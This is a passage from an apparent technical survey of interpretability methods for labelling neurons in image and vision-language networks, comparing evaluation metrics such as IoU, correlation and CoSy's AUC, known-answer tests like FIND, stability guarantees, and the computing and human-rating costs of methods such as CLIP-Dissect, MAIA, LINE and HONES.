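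Wang and colleagues report that the sharing pattern also holds on three other datasets, but the figures are doubtful. The largest drops for the four tasks, 36.50%, 21.00%, 24.80% and 5.35%, are exactly those they report for masking Qwen's entire top 1% on the original photographs. Since the second test used different images and smaller groups of neurons, a copying error is again likely, so the figures shouldn't count as confirmation.

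### Rescaling the neurons

If some neurons are especially important for a task, adjusting them might improve the model. Wang and colleagues froze the model's weights and multiplied each selected neuron's activation by a learned factor. For each task, they selected neurons from the most damaging shared group. During training, a penalty kept the adjusted model's predictions close to the original ones.

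The gains were small. Accuracy on questions rose from 65.2% to 67.3% in LLaVA and from 67.5% to 69.1% in Qwen. Averaged over the four tasks, scores rose by 2.2 points in LLaVA and 1.4 in Qwen. Learning the same number of factors for random neurons brought no gain, so the choice of neurons mattered. But the researchers didn't try adjusting task-specific neurons, so we can't tell from this experiment whether adjusting shared neurons works better. When they applied the learned factors to other datasets without further training, the average gains shrank to 0.5 and 0.3 points.

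The HONES paper reports that every improvement for LLaVA is statistically significant, with p below 0.001, but this doesn't fit its own figures. It calculates p by repeatedly drawing 500 test examples and comparing the scores. For captioning, the average gain was 1.22 points with a standard deviation of 0.90, so roughly 9% of the draws should show no gain, which gives a two-sided p of about 0.17. The improvement may still be real, because drawing only 500 examples from a test set of 3,000 exaggerates the uncertainty.

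In *Attribution and Application of Multiple Neurons in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also improved question answering by adjusting neuron activations.

### Other divisions: culture, modality and reasoning

Zhao and colleagues looked for neurons in vision-language models that are tied to particular cultures, using questions about topics such as local food and landmarks from 25 cultural groups. They chose neurons by the gap between how often each is active for its top culture and for its second-highest. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, masking 1% of neurons lowered accuracy by 5.52 percentage points on the matching culture and 0.64 on the others, while masking random neurons lowered it by 0.19. Activation statistics can therefore find specialised neurons if they compare conditions instead of ranking overall activity. The effect was much weaker in a version of LLaVA, where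 accuracy fell by 1.39 points on the matching culture and 0.63 on the others.

Sharing can also depend on whether the model gets its information from text or from an image. In *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the same facts with the subject either named in the text or shown in a picture. They scored neurons by their push towards the answer at the last token, much as HONES does but without the attention heads. In InstructBLIP, the top 1,000 neurons for the two kinds of question had an overlap score of only 0.022. When the question included both the name and the picture, the top neurons were nearly the same as for the picture alone, with a score of about 0.93. All four HONES tasks include a picture, which may explain some of the sharing between them.

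*NeuPAT* (2026) reports a very different result, with about 45% of neurons shared between language and vision and about 20% specialised for each. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because they come from different methods. *NeuPAT* assigns a role to every neuron and counts those that respond strongly to both kinds of input as shared, whereas Fu and colleagues compare only the neurons with the highest scores for particular facts. The groups in HONES also depend on how neurons are selected, in this case by taking the top 1%.

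Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?*, compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a text-only mathematics model from the same family. They defined a neuron more broadly, as a row or column of a weight matrix, and included the attention step. Of the 6,312 neurons that either model relied on for multi-step problems, both relied on 4,703 (74.5%). Switching off the shared neurons reduced accuracy on a visual mathematics test to zero in three vision-language models, while switching off random neurons reduced it much less. The researchers conclude that the shared neurons are specific to reasoning. But a model that can no longer produce sensible text would also score zero, as LLaVA presumably would after losing the five neurons that Lu and colleagues identified. Testing the models on simple captions or ordinary conversation would help to show whether they had lost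 only reasoning or the ability to produce sensible text at all.

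## Testing whether a unit's label is correct

HONES ranks neurons without describing them, but methods that assign labels can assign wrong ones. Hidden units have no known correct labels to check against, so researchers have devised several indirect tests. These tests differ in which labelling methods they rank best, partly because they penalise different mistakes.

### How a label can be wrong

Suppose a unit responds to bicycles and motorbikes. The label "vehicle" is too broad, because the unit doesn't respond to cars or trains, and "bicycle" is too narrow, because it leaves out motorbikes. Polysemantic units often get labels that are too narrow, since a labeling method may name one of the unit's concepts and miss the rest.

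A label may also fit only the unit's strongest activations. If a unit responds to both bicycles and motorbikes, but more strongly to bicycles, its top images may all show bicycles, and "bicycle" will seem correct to anyone who checks only those images.

Some labels fit the images but name the wrong cause. If every two-wheeler in the probe dataset has spoked wheels, a unit labeled "two-wheeler" may respond to spokes instead, and no score computed from these images could reveal the error. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* gives the example of a unit in a chest X-ray network that seems to represent lung opacity but responds to hospital-specific markings.

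A method may also return a different label when someone runs it again, or return no label. When Oikarinen and colleagues used MAIA to label 100 units in each of two networks, the first run produced no description for about 10 units in a ResNet-50 and about 20 in a ViT-B/16.

### What each score rewards

Suppose the probe dataset has 1,000 images and the invented unit is active on 40 of them, 20 with bicycles and 20 with motorbikes. Another 160 images show other vehicles. For a given label, a hit is an image that shows the concept and activates the unit. A miss activates the unit without showing the concept, and a false alarm shows the concept without activating the unit. Then

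recall = hits / (hits + misses)

precision = hits / (hits + false alarms)

IoU = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

| Label | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Recall | Precision | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Two-wheeler | 40 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Vehicle | 40 | 0 | 160 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.41 |

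Neither recall nor precision alone is enough to identify the right label, because "vehicle" has perfect recall and "bicycle" has perfect precision. IoU and correlation are both highest for "two-wheeler", the right label. Accuracy, the share of images on which label and unit agree, is a worse test than any of these. If the dataset contains no penguins, the label "penguin" agrees with the unit on all 960 inactive images and scores 96%, while "vehicle" scores 84%.

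These definitions follow Oikarinen and colleagues, who treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activity. Other researchers treat the unit as a detector of the concept, which swaps the meanings of recall and precision.

### One framework and two sanity checks

Oikarinen and colleagues' framework, NeuronEval, treats most tests of a label as a comparison of two lists. One list, a, holds the unit's activation on each image, and the other, c, holds the probability that each image shows the concept the label names. The label's score is a function s(a, c). Tests differ in which function they use, where the values in c come from, whether they compare whole images or smaller pieces such as pixels, and which images they include.

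The framework covers 19 earlier methods. Network Dissection scores labels by intersection over union (IoU), using human annotations of pixels as the concept values. The 2017 check with crowd workers measured roughly recall, because raters saw only images that activated the unit. MILAN's comparison with human descriptions falls outside the framework, and Oikarinen and colleagues consider it unreliable because it assumes that every unit has a single correct description.

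They then tested 18 metrics by corrupting correct concept values. In the missing labels test, they deleted a random half of a concept's positive labels, which imitates a label that is too narrow. In the extra labels test, they added positive labels to random images until the concept had twice as many, which imitates a label that is too broad. A good metric should give a lower score in both cases. A metric passed if its score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of units in each test. They used units from vision and language networks, as well as simulated units that match a concept exactly.

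The table shows how often the score of a real unit's label decreased, for ten of the metrics:

| Metric | Half the labels deleted | Labels doubled | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% | no |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | no |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | no |
| AUC, as in the tests of LINE | 53% | 100% | no |
| Mean activation difference | 60% | 99% | no |
| Correlation on top and random images | 88% | 60% | no |
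| IoU | 94% | 100% | yes |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | yes |
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | yes |

AUPRC is the area under a curve that plots precision against recall. The F1-score, the fifth metric to pass, equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so it always ranks labels in the same order as IoU.

Most failures occur because units are rarely active and concepts rarely appear. AUC compares images that show the concept with images that don't. With ties counted as half, the invented unit's AUC is 1 for "two-wheeler" and 0.99 for "bicycle", because only 20 of the 980 images without bicycles show motorbikes. If the unit were active on one image in 10,000, the two AUCs would differ by far less than 0.001, but the IoU of "bicycle" would still be 0.50.

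Correlation passes on a random sample of images but fails when half the sample is images that most strongly activate the unit, because this sampling makes correlation behave more like recall. Chiaburu and colleagues tested explanations of dictionary features on five strongly activating images and five random ones, so their scores may have favoured explanations that were too broad.

Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the metrics on units with known concepts, mostly output units, by checking whether correct labels scored higher than incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation reached 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, AUPRC 0.84, IoU 0.81 and recall 0.67. Precision reached 0.80, almost as high as IoU, although it had failed the missing labels test. Precision does not detect when a label is too narrow, but probably few of the incorrect labels in this comparison were narrower versions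 of the correct one.

They recommend the five metrics that passed, but warn that adding a constant to all of a unit's activations changes its cosine similarity. Passing the tests is a minimum requirement and doesn't establish how high a score has to be, so the fact that IoU passes doesn't make Network Dissection's IoU cut-off of 0.04 more convincing.

A high score also needs a baseline, because without one a reader could give training too much credit for it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared fully trained sparse autoencoders with versions that had some parts fixed at random values. The fully trained versions scored 0.90 for interpretability, and the partly random ones scored 0.87.

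### CoSy: generating images from the label

Correlation and IoU require knowing which images show a concept, and no dataset records this for every phrase a method like MILAN might write. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, solve this by generating images from the label. An image generator, Stable Diffusion XL by default, draws pictures of the label, and the network processes them along with a control set of real photographs. The program averages the unit's activation map for each image and computes two scores. One is the AUC, which compares the generated images with the control images. The other is the mean activation difference (MAD):

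MAD = (mean activation on generated images − mean activation on control images) / standard deviation on control images

To check CoSy, the researchers used it to score true and random class names as labels for the output units of four ImageNet networks. The average AUC was 0.98 or 0.99 for true names and between 0.44 and 0.49 for random ones. This shows that CoSy can detect a completely wrong label, but not that it can detect one that is slightly too narrow.

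They then scored labels from MILAN, CLIP-Dissect and INVERT for 50 units from the second-to-last layer of each of six networks.

| Network | Training images | AUC: MILAN | AUC: CLIP-Dissect | AUC: INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
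| DenseNet-161 | Places365 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50 | Places365 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

INVERT has the highest or joint highest AUC on five networks, but it selects its labels by AUC, which Kopf and colleagues acknowledge may favour it. CLIP-Dissect has the best MAD on five of the six networks. The choice between these two methods therefore depends on which score is used, while MILAN comes last on both scores.

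Kopf and colleagues suggest that MILAN scores poorly in part because labels such as "white areas" and "similar patterns" are hard to depict. That can't be the whole explanation, because MILAN also had the lowest correlation of eight methods in an automated test by Oikarinen and colleagues that used only real photographs, on both a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16. MILAN had beaten Network Dissection in 2022, when labels were judged by their agreement with people who had seen only each unit's top regions.

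In a ResNet-18, scores were generally lower in earlier layers. As with MAIA, these lower scores may be due to flaws in the generated pictures rather than in the labels.

Like LINE's score and SIEVE's activation rate, CoSy favours narrow labels. For the invented unit, "bicycle" could score as well as "two-wheeler". Oikarinen and colleagues explain that a better metric wouldn't fix this, because CoSy treats every control photograph as lacking the concept, though some may show it. A metric that penalised narrow labels would therefore also penalise correct labels because of those photographs. They suggest using generated images only to measure precision, having people judge real images to measure recall, and combining the two into an F1-score.

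### FIND and later tests with known answers

Another way to get known correct labels is to build the functions to be described. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) contains more than 2,000 functions with known behaviour, none of which processes images. About half work on numbers and most of the rest on strings of letters. A smaller group responds to words, with a language model simulating the unit.

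The system under test can only choose inputs to a function, observe the outputs and write a description, without seeing the function's code. In one run, GPT-4 had to identify a function for road transport. It found that "car" scored 0.98, "bicycle" 0.41 and "airplane" 0.001, and concluded after more tests that the function responds to ground vehicles. Another language model graded such descriptions by choosing which of three inputs fitted the description, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

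The best agent, based on GPT-4, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. On word functions that respond to one or two concepts, it scored 0.56 when it had to find its own inputs and 0.89 when it received ten example words, two of them relevant, and ran no experiments. Without the examples, it tended to try simple words such as "apple" and "dog", which reveal little about a function for arachnids. Experiments are of limited use if they start from uninformative inputs, which supports MAIA's practice of looking at a unit's top images first.

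FIND is now mainly of historical interest because its agents used models from 2023. The same research group extended the idea to images in the MAIA study, which used 85 artificial units. Three of the group's members also worked on *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), which examines language model circuits, groups of components that together perform a task. In that study, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 described components whose roles other researchers had already published, and GPT-5 judged whether the descriptions matched the published roles.

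The agent seemed competitive with the human experts, but Haklay and colleagues found that the published answers were a poor standard for judging it. Researchers had described one component as attending to the previous word or word fragment, but it gave that position the most attention in only 42% of 150 texts. The agent also seemed to have memorised the published findings for at least one task, and it could guess others from superficial cues. Haklay and colleagues propose testing instead whether components with the same supposed function are interchangeable. Newly generated functions like FIND's avoid both problems, though they may be simpler than anything a network learns.

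### Guarantees about labels

A label's score depends on which images are in the probe dataset. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* uses statistical learning theory to derive a bound on how much the score could differ on new images of the same kind. The theory is normally used to study how well a network's performance on its training examples carries over to new ones.

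The first guarantee assumes that the list of possible labels is finite and that the probe images are independent random draws from the images of interest. With probability at least 1 − δ, every label's measured score is then within r of its true score. The label with the highest measured score therefore has a true score at most 2r below that of the best label in the list. For accuracy, with m labels and n images,

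r = √( ln(2m/δ) / (2n) )

With 20,000 words, 50,000 images and δ = 0.05, r is about 0.012, so the chosen label's accuracy is within 0.023 of the best. But accuracy is a poor metric for labels. For IoU computed over images, n counts only the images that activate the unit or show the concept. With 500 such images, 2r is 0.23. Network Dissection's labels often have an IoU of about 0.05, computed over pixels rather than whole images. Even allowing for that difference, a guarantee this loose would be almost useless for them.

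Broden combines five image collections, so at best the guarantee covers similar images, not everything the network will encounter in use. The best label in a list may still be wrong because the right one is missing or because the metric favours broad labels.

The second part of the study concerns stability. Its procedure, Bootstrap Explanation, returns a set of labels instead of one:

1. A program makes 100 new versions of the probe dataset by drawing images from the original at random, with repeats allowed.
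2. It runs the labelling method on each version.
3. It adds labels to the set, starting with the most frequent, until the set accounts for at least 95 of the 100 runs.

If 60 runs returned "bicycle", 30 "two-wheeler", 7 "motorbike" and 3 "helmet", the set would contain the first three labels. The study gives a minimum probability that such a set contains the right label. This probability depends on how likely a single run is to go wrong, and is not the same as the 95%, which is the share of runs that the set covers. The proof assumes that the right label is in the list of candidates and that its true score is higher than every other label's by a fixed margin.

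Nobody knows this margin for a real unit, and it may be tiny when the list contains near-synonyms. In the IoU example with 500 images and 20,000 words, the margin would have to exceed about 0.21 for the calculation to give any guarantee. The calculation also treats the 100 runs as independent, but they all reuse the same original images, so an unrepresentative probe dataset could bias every run in the same way. In addition, the formula in the theorem differs from the one in its proof. For now, the procedure is better for measuring stability than for calculating exact probabilities.

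As a measure of stability, it gives useful results. The table shows how often the most frequent label appeared, and how many labels it took to cover 90% of the runs:

| Network | CLIP-Dissect: top label | Network Dissection: top label | CLIP-Dissect: labels needed | Network Dissection: labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67% | 79% | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 51% | 91% | 5.9 | 1.3 |
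| ConvNeXt | 54% | 28% | 5.6 | 7.0 |

A label can be stable and still be bad. Network Dissection was most stable on the ViT-B/16. But in the automated test by Oikarinen and colleagues, a version of it had an average correlation of 0.03 on the same architecture, compared with 0.18 for CLIP-Dissect. The two studies didn't examine exactly the same variables, but the contrast is large.

### Models that grade their own labels

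Many tests use a model to decide whether an image shows a concept. If the same model, or one like it, also helped to choose the label, the test may repeat the labeling mistakes. A grader based on CLIP might approve CLIP-Dissect's label "zebra" for a unit that probably responds to stripes. LINE's AUC scores are similarly circular because of its image generator.

The ranking of linear explanations used SigLIP models for both labelling and scoring, which raises the same concern. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk which images showed the concept in each label. Judging every image in ImageNet's validation set would have cost about $600 per label. They reduced this to $0.72 by having two raters judge each of 90 images. They mostly chose images that strongly activated the unit and that SigLIP rated as likely to show the concept, then weighted the answers to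 correct for the uneven selection.

Raters made mistakes on about 13% of images, even for clear concepts such as "lizard". For a concept that appears in one image in 1,000, that rate would produce about 130 false reports for every real example. The researchers therefore combined the ratings with a prior, an estimate of how likely an image is to show the concept before anyone rates it. One version used 1% for every image and the other used SigLIP's estimate. The table gives the average correlation for 100 units per network:

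| Method | ResNet-50: fixed prior | ResNet-50: SigLIP prior | ViT-B/16: fixed prior | ViT-B/16: SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear explanations, one concept | 0.178 | 0.211 | 0.151 | 0.238 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.182 | 0.123 | 0.186 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.166 | 0.067 | 0.090 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.164 | 0.077 | 0.121 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.131 | 0.094 | 0.152 |

Linear explanations ranked first even with the fixed prior, so their lead doesn't come only from using SigLIP both to produce and to evaluate the explanations. But the lead was small. On the ResNet-50, they beat Describe-and-Dissect by 0.02, with standard errors of just over 0.01 for each method. On the ViT-B/16, their lead over CLIP-Dissect grew from 0.03 with the fixed prior to 0.05 when SigLIP supplied the prior, as would be expected if this circularity inflated it.

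MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, which rely on large language models, did no better overall than simpler methods. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is because the two methods focus on the strongest activations and are less consistent from unit to unit. MAIA's good results in 2024 are compatible with this finding, since those tests mainly measured whether a label identifies what strongly activates a unit.

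A model that grades its own explanations doesn't always inflate their scores. *AgentHallu* (2026) reports that, compared with human ratings, a judge based on GPT-5 did not favour GPT-5's explanations over those of other models. Those explanations concerned why AI agents had failed at tasks, so the result may not apply to unit labels. Using a different model as the judge helps reduce self-preference, but models trained on similar captioned pictures can still make the same mistakes.

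Human annotations that predate the labels avoid the problem. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, match dictionary features of CLIP and DINOv2 to concepts that people have annotated. They check the matches by changing particular attributes, which can reveal when a feature only co-occurs with a concept. They found that enlarging the dictionary can make features respond less consistently to these changes, so the features of a larger dictionary aren't necessarily easier to label correctly.

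## Costs and coverage of the methods compared

Checking one label with human raters cost Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues $0.72. At that price, checking one label for each of the 36,864 feed-forward units in ViT-B/16 would cost about $26,500, not including the cost of producing the labels. Some methods could produce them in under an hour, while others would need months on a single graphics processor (GPU).

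| Method | Preparation | Work per image | Work per unit and concept | Tested on | Units labelled | Result concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 1,197 concepts marked in 63,305 images | One pass | One mask comparison per pair of unit and concept | Five convolutional architectures; scenes, objects, captions, self-supervised tasks | About 15% to 40% of AlexNet's fifth layer, depending on training | Selectivity |
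| Logical formulas | The same catalogue | One pass | About 33,000 formulas per unit for each added concept | Convolutional networks; mostly scenes | All | Selectivity |
| MILAN | 60,000 human descriptions | One pass | 50 candidate phrases per unit | AlexNet, ResNet, DINO, BigGAN; objects, scenes, image generation | All | Selectivity |
| CLIP-Dissect | A word list | One pass, plus one through CLIP | One score per pair of unit and word | ResNets, transformers; objects, scenes | 70% to 78% above the suggested cut-off | Selectivity |
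| MAIA | None | One pass | Several rounds of new images and model calls per unit | ResNets, transformers; objects, captions, self-supervision | 80% to 90% of small samples on the first run | Selectivity |
| LINE | 1,000 class names | One pass | 21 concepts per unit, five generated images each | ResNets, ViT-B/16, DINOv3; objects, scenes | All of 100 per network | Selectivity |
| Machine Interpretability Score | Human scores to fit one constant | One pass, plus image similarities | 20 tasks per unit, no concepts | 835 networks with ImageNet training | None (gives a score) | Selectivity |
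| Ablation | Test images with correct answers | One pass per unit removed | No concepts | AlexNet, VGG-16; scenes, faces, objects, text | None | Use |
| Dictionary features of DINOv2 | A trained autoencoder and three readouts | One pass | One product per feature and output | Classification, segmentation, depth | Selected features, named by people | Both |
| HONES | Correct answers for each task | About 30 passes, after a search for important heads | All neurons together, no concepts | LLaVA, Qwen; four tasks | None (gives a ranking) | Use |

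Almost all the automatic labels come from networks trained on one task. The studies that measured how units are used across several tasks either didn't label the units or had people label them.

### How the cost grows

One pass over the probe dataset gives the activations of every unit, so the computation time for this step depends on the images and the size of the network, and hardly at all on how many units are labeled. The step also takes little time compared with generating images. When Zaigrajew and colleagues timed each stage of LINE, running the network under study took 0.3% to 0.4% of the total time.

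The number of comparisons needed to match units with concepts is the number of units times the number of concepts. Network Dissection's 1,197 concepts and the 256 units of AlexNet's fifth layer make 306,432 pairs. A ResNet layer with 2,048 units makes about 2.45 million, and the 36,864 units of ViT-B/16 make 44 million. With 20,000 words, CLIP-Dissect would have 737 million pairs for the same transformer. Each of its comparisons takes much less computation, though, because it uses one number for each of 100 images instead of masks for tens of thousands. CLIP also processes the images and words only once, and the resulting scores can be reused for any number of networks.

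Methods that generate images or call a vision-language model must repeat that work for every unit. LINE generates five pictures for each of 21 concepts, or 105 pictures per unit. Covering all of ViT-B/16's feed-forward units would take 3.9 million pictures.

### Reported times and prices

Oikarinen and Weng timed four methods on the same five layers of a ResNet-50, which have 3,904 units in total. CLIP-Dissect was about 14 times faster than MILAN, more than 60 times faster than Network Dissection and more than 200 times faster than logical formulas. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports that running MAIA cost about $65 for 100 units in the last stage of a ResNet-50 and $116 for 100 feed-forward units in the last block of a ViT-B/16. Both prices include second attempts at units for which the first run returned no description. The researchers ran MAIA with GPT-4o, which cost less than its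 original model and performed better.

The last column below multiplies each method's cost per unit by 36,864.

| Method | Reported cost | Hardware or model | Year | Cost per unit | Cost for 36,864 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 3 min 50 s for 3,904 units | Tesla P100 | 2022 | 0.06 s | 36 minutes |
| MILAN | 55 min 30 s for 3,904 units | Tesla P100 | 2022 | 0.85 s | 9 hours |
| Network Dissection | over 4 hours for 3,904 units | Tesla P100 | 2022 | over 3.6 s | over 37 hours |
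| Logical formulas | well over 14 hours for 3,904 units | Tesla P100 | 2022 | over 12 s | over 5 days |
| LINE | 63.5 hours for 600 variables | A100 and H100 | 2026 | 381 s | 162 days |
| MAIA | $116 for 100 units | GPT-4o | 2025 | $1.16 | $43,000 |

These are rough estimates. The first four methods spend part of their time passing the images through the network, which doesn't take longer with more units, and a transformer and a ResNet take different amounts of time per image. The LINE figure comes from variables in ViT-B/16 other than its feed-forward units, but that should matter little because the network itself takes so little of the total time. LINE also ran on much newer GPUs than CLIP-Dissect, so the real difference between them is even larger than the table shows.

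The times do not include preparation. MILAN would take much longer than 9 hours if someone first had to collect 60,000 new descriptions for medical images. CLIP-Dissect avoids that work only where a suitable version of CLIP already exists.

The differences between the first three methods hardly matter for a single network, since even two days on one old GPU is manageable, but they do matter for surveys. The Machine Interpretability Score covered more than 70 million units. At the rates above, CLIP-Dissect would need about seven weeks on one GPU to label that many, MILAN almost two years and LINE about 850 years.

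Using human participants would have cost far more than any of these. In an earlier version of their study, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel estimated that such a survey would cost over $1 billion. They scaled up the cost of their experiment on 767 units, which was at least $12,000. Their estimate of $25,000 for all of GoogLeNet implies a lower price of about $3.60 per unit, perhaps because the $12,000 also paid for testing two of the networks under several conditions. Even at the lower price, the survey would have cost $250 million.

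Labelling every unit in a layer allows analyses that labelling a sample doesn't. Oikarinen and Weng labelled the 2,048 units in the last stage of a ResNet-50 and examined all their roughly two million connections to the output units. Units with a stronger connection tended to have more similar labels. The correlation was only 0.12 over all the connections, but 0.26 over the 50,000 strongest. LINE would take more than a week on one GPU to produce the labels for this experiment.

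### Memory for activations

Storing activation maps can be a bigger problem than computing them. Broden contains 63,305 images, according to Zhou and colleagues. AlexNet's fifth layer produces 256 maps of 13 by 13 values for each image, or 2.7 billion values for the whole dataset. At four bytes each, they take up 11 gigabytes.

ViT-B/16 divides a standard image into 196 patches and has 36,864 feed-forward units, so the same images would produce 457 billion values, or 1.8 terabytes. Processing one block at a time reduces this to about 150 gigabytes. Another solution is to run the images through the network twice, first to find each unit's threshold and then to store only whether each value exceeds it. This takes one bit per value, or 57 gigabytes for the whole network.

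Methods that need only one number per unit and image require much less space. For CLIP-Dissect, the activations of all 36,864 units on Broden would fit in 9.3 gigabytes.

LINE's memory requirements come from its generator and language model. Zaigrajew and colleagues specify at least 16 gigabytes of GPU memory and 32 gigabytes of RAM for one unit. They processed units in batches of 50 for speed, but for some networks these batches exceeded the memory of their A100 GPUs.

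Sparse autoencoders require a lot of storage before any labelling begins. DINOv2 produces 261 tokens of 768 numbers per image, so storing the tokens for the 1.4 million photographs used by Fel and colleagues would take about 1.1 terabytes. They build 32,000 features from 128,000 representative activations, which would take 4.1 billion weights if stored in full, far more than the version of DINOv2 they studied has. Labelling these 32,000 features with LINE, instead of the original 768 variables, would take about 140 days for one layer.

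### The cost of measuring use

Ablating units one at a time requires a new run over the test images for every unit. Testing all of ViT-B/16's feed-forward units on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images takes 1.8 billion image passes, although starting each run from the block that contains the unit can save time. One run can cover every task in a network with several output layers, but a vision-language model needs a separate run for each task because the instruction changes.

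Once HONES has found LLaVA's 30 important attention heads, it needs only 31 runs per example to score all 352,256 neurons, because it doesn't test them one by one. Wang and colleagues compared its speed on question answering with the speeds of a gradient-based method and Group Patching, which intervenes on groups of neurons. They used a Tesla V100 and averaged over ten trials of 200 examples.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B, seconds per example | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, seconds per example |
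|---|---|---|
| HONES | 8.3 | 10.2 |
| QRNCA (gradients) | 46.5 | 53.8 |
| Group Patching | 82.4 | 106.2 |

At these rates, ranking LLaVA's neurons on all 7,000 photographs set aside for this purpose would take 16 hours with HONES and almost a week with Group Patching.

The comparison probably leaves out the search for important heads. LLaVA's language model has 1,024 heads, so testing each one on a single example would take 1,024 runs. Finishing them in 8.3 seconds would require about 8 milliseconds per run, which is implausibly fast for a model of this size on a V100. The search can use fewer examples, and its results can be reused in many later experiments, but HONES may have little or no speed advantage for someone analysing a new task from scratch. Wang and colleagues list the computation needed for the repeated runs as a limitation, which is partly why they studied models of about seven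 billion parameters rather than 70 billion.

### Limits that money removes and limits that it does not

With a larger budget, researchers can apply any of these methods to more layers, networks and probe images. They can also collect human ratings, or repeat runs to find out which labels are stable. Other limits remain even with unlimited computing time.

People can add missing concepts to Network Dissection by outlining more objects, or to CLIP-Dissect by adding words to its list, but they first have to think of those concepts. Running LINE for more rounds may not solve this either, since its gains level off after about 15. For specialised images, the obstacle may be the lack of a model that can recognise or draw them well.

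Using weak activations takes little extra computing, because the pass over the probe dataset already records them along with strong ones. Linear explanations include them and still leave most of a typical unit's behaviour unexplained. Oikarinen and Weng note that some units may do different things at different levels of activation, and a short label can't describe such a unit however much computing goes into choosing it.

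A larger budget makes it feasible to test every pair of units for interactions, but not every larger group. ViT-B/16's feed-forward units form 679 million pairs, and testing each pair for one second would take more than 21 years on one GPU. A large computing cluster could manage that, but there are over 8 trillion groups of three, and redundancy may involve dozens of units. Researchers therefore have to sample groups or use a theory about which units belong together to choose them.

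**Tasks outside the probe dataset.** A unit that responds only to X-rays will seem inactive on holiday photographs, and one that matters only for counting may seem useless if nobody tests counting. Adding a task to HONES is fairly easy once someone has suitable images with correct answers. Knowing which tasks to add is harder, especially for a vision-language model, whose users can ask for almost anything.

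### Ways to economise

The simplest way to reduce the amount of labeling is to label only a random sample of units. A sample of 100 units is enough to estimate the share that respond to objects to within about 10 percentage points, and a sample of 1,000 to within about 3, whatever the size of the network. Sampling does not work when the aim is to find every unit that responds to faces, as in MILAN's audit of networks trained on blurred photographs.

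To find the units that respond to a given concept, researchers can examine every unit with a method that needs little compute, then test the candidates with one that needs more. For example, CLIP-Dissect could list all the units that might respond to faces, and MAIA could then run experiments on those. The first step must include even weak candidates, because the second can't recover a unit that the first one missed.

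Researchers can also screen for units that seem easy to describe. SIEVE screens by the ratio between a unit's strong and typical activations. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) offers easily computed measures of how clear or polysemantic a unit's top images seem, and of how much units duplicate one another. In its user studies, these measures often did better than the human participants. But the choice of measure can affect which units pass. Smaller and less accurate convolutional networks usually score as less interpretable on SemanticLens's measures, whereas more accurate networks tend to have lower Machine Interpretability Scores. Screening for clarity also makes a network look more understandable than it is, unless researchers report how many units they excluded.

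Screening by importance avoids this problem. In an experiment with dog breeds and misleading backgrounds, Rott Shaham and colleagues used a statistical method to choose 50 of 512 units and ran MAIA only on those. At the later price of $0.65 per unit, that would cost about $33, instead of $333 for all 512. A classifier using the 22 units that MAIA accepted was 83.7% accurate, compared with 75.7% for one using 22 units chosen by the statistical method alone.

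However, the same method reached 86.5% when the researchers used 320 images with evenly mixed breeds and backgrounds, both to choose 22 units and to train the classifier. MAIA did not have these images. Anyone who can collect a few hundred such images may get a better result without an agent, but they would have to know in advance that the background was the problem.

HONES could also be used to select which neurons to describe. The top 1% it ranks for one task is about 3,500 of LLaVA's neurons. If an agent cost $1.16 per neuron there as well, describing these would cost about $4,100, compared with $409,000 for all of LLaVA's neurons. The selected neurons would be the ones most worth describing for that task, but the results would provide little information about the rest of the model.

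Most of LINE's running time could be cut without changing the method. Image generation takes 88% of the time, and Zaigrajew and colleagues recommend a smaller or distilled image generator, or fewer rounds. Even if image generation took no time, the other 12% would still amount to about 20 days for ViT-B/16's feed-forward units, so a faster generator can make LINE at most about eight times faster.

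Reusing pictures would also remove nearly half of the image generation needed to label all 36,864 units. LINE fixes the generator's random seed, so a concept always produces the same pictures, and ten of the 21 concepts for each unit come from a list of 1,000 class names. Someone labelling every unit could generate 5,000 pictures of these classes once instead of 1.8 million during the search.

Free models and fewer steps can make agents cheaper to run, and *AnyBottle* uses both with MAIA. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), a system called Delphi also cut the cost of scoring explanations about 150-fold compared with an earlier OpenAI system, by using open models and a simpler test. Delphi scores features of language models, so the saving for vision units could be quite different.

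### Shared catalogues

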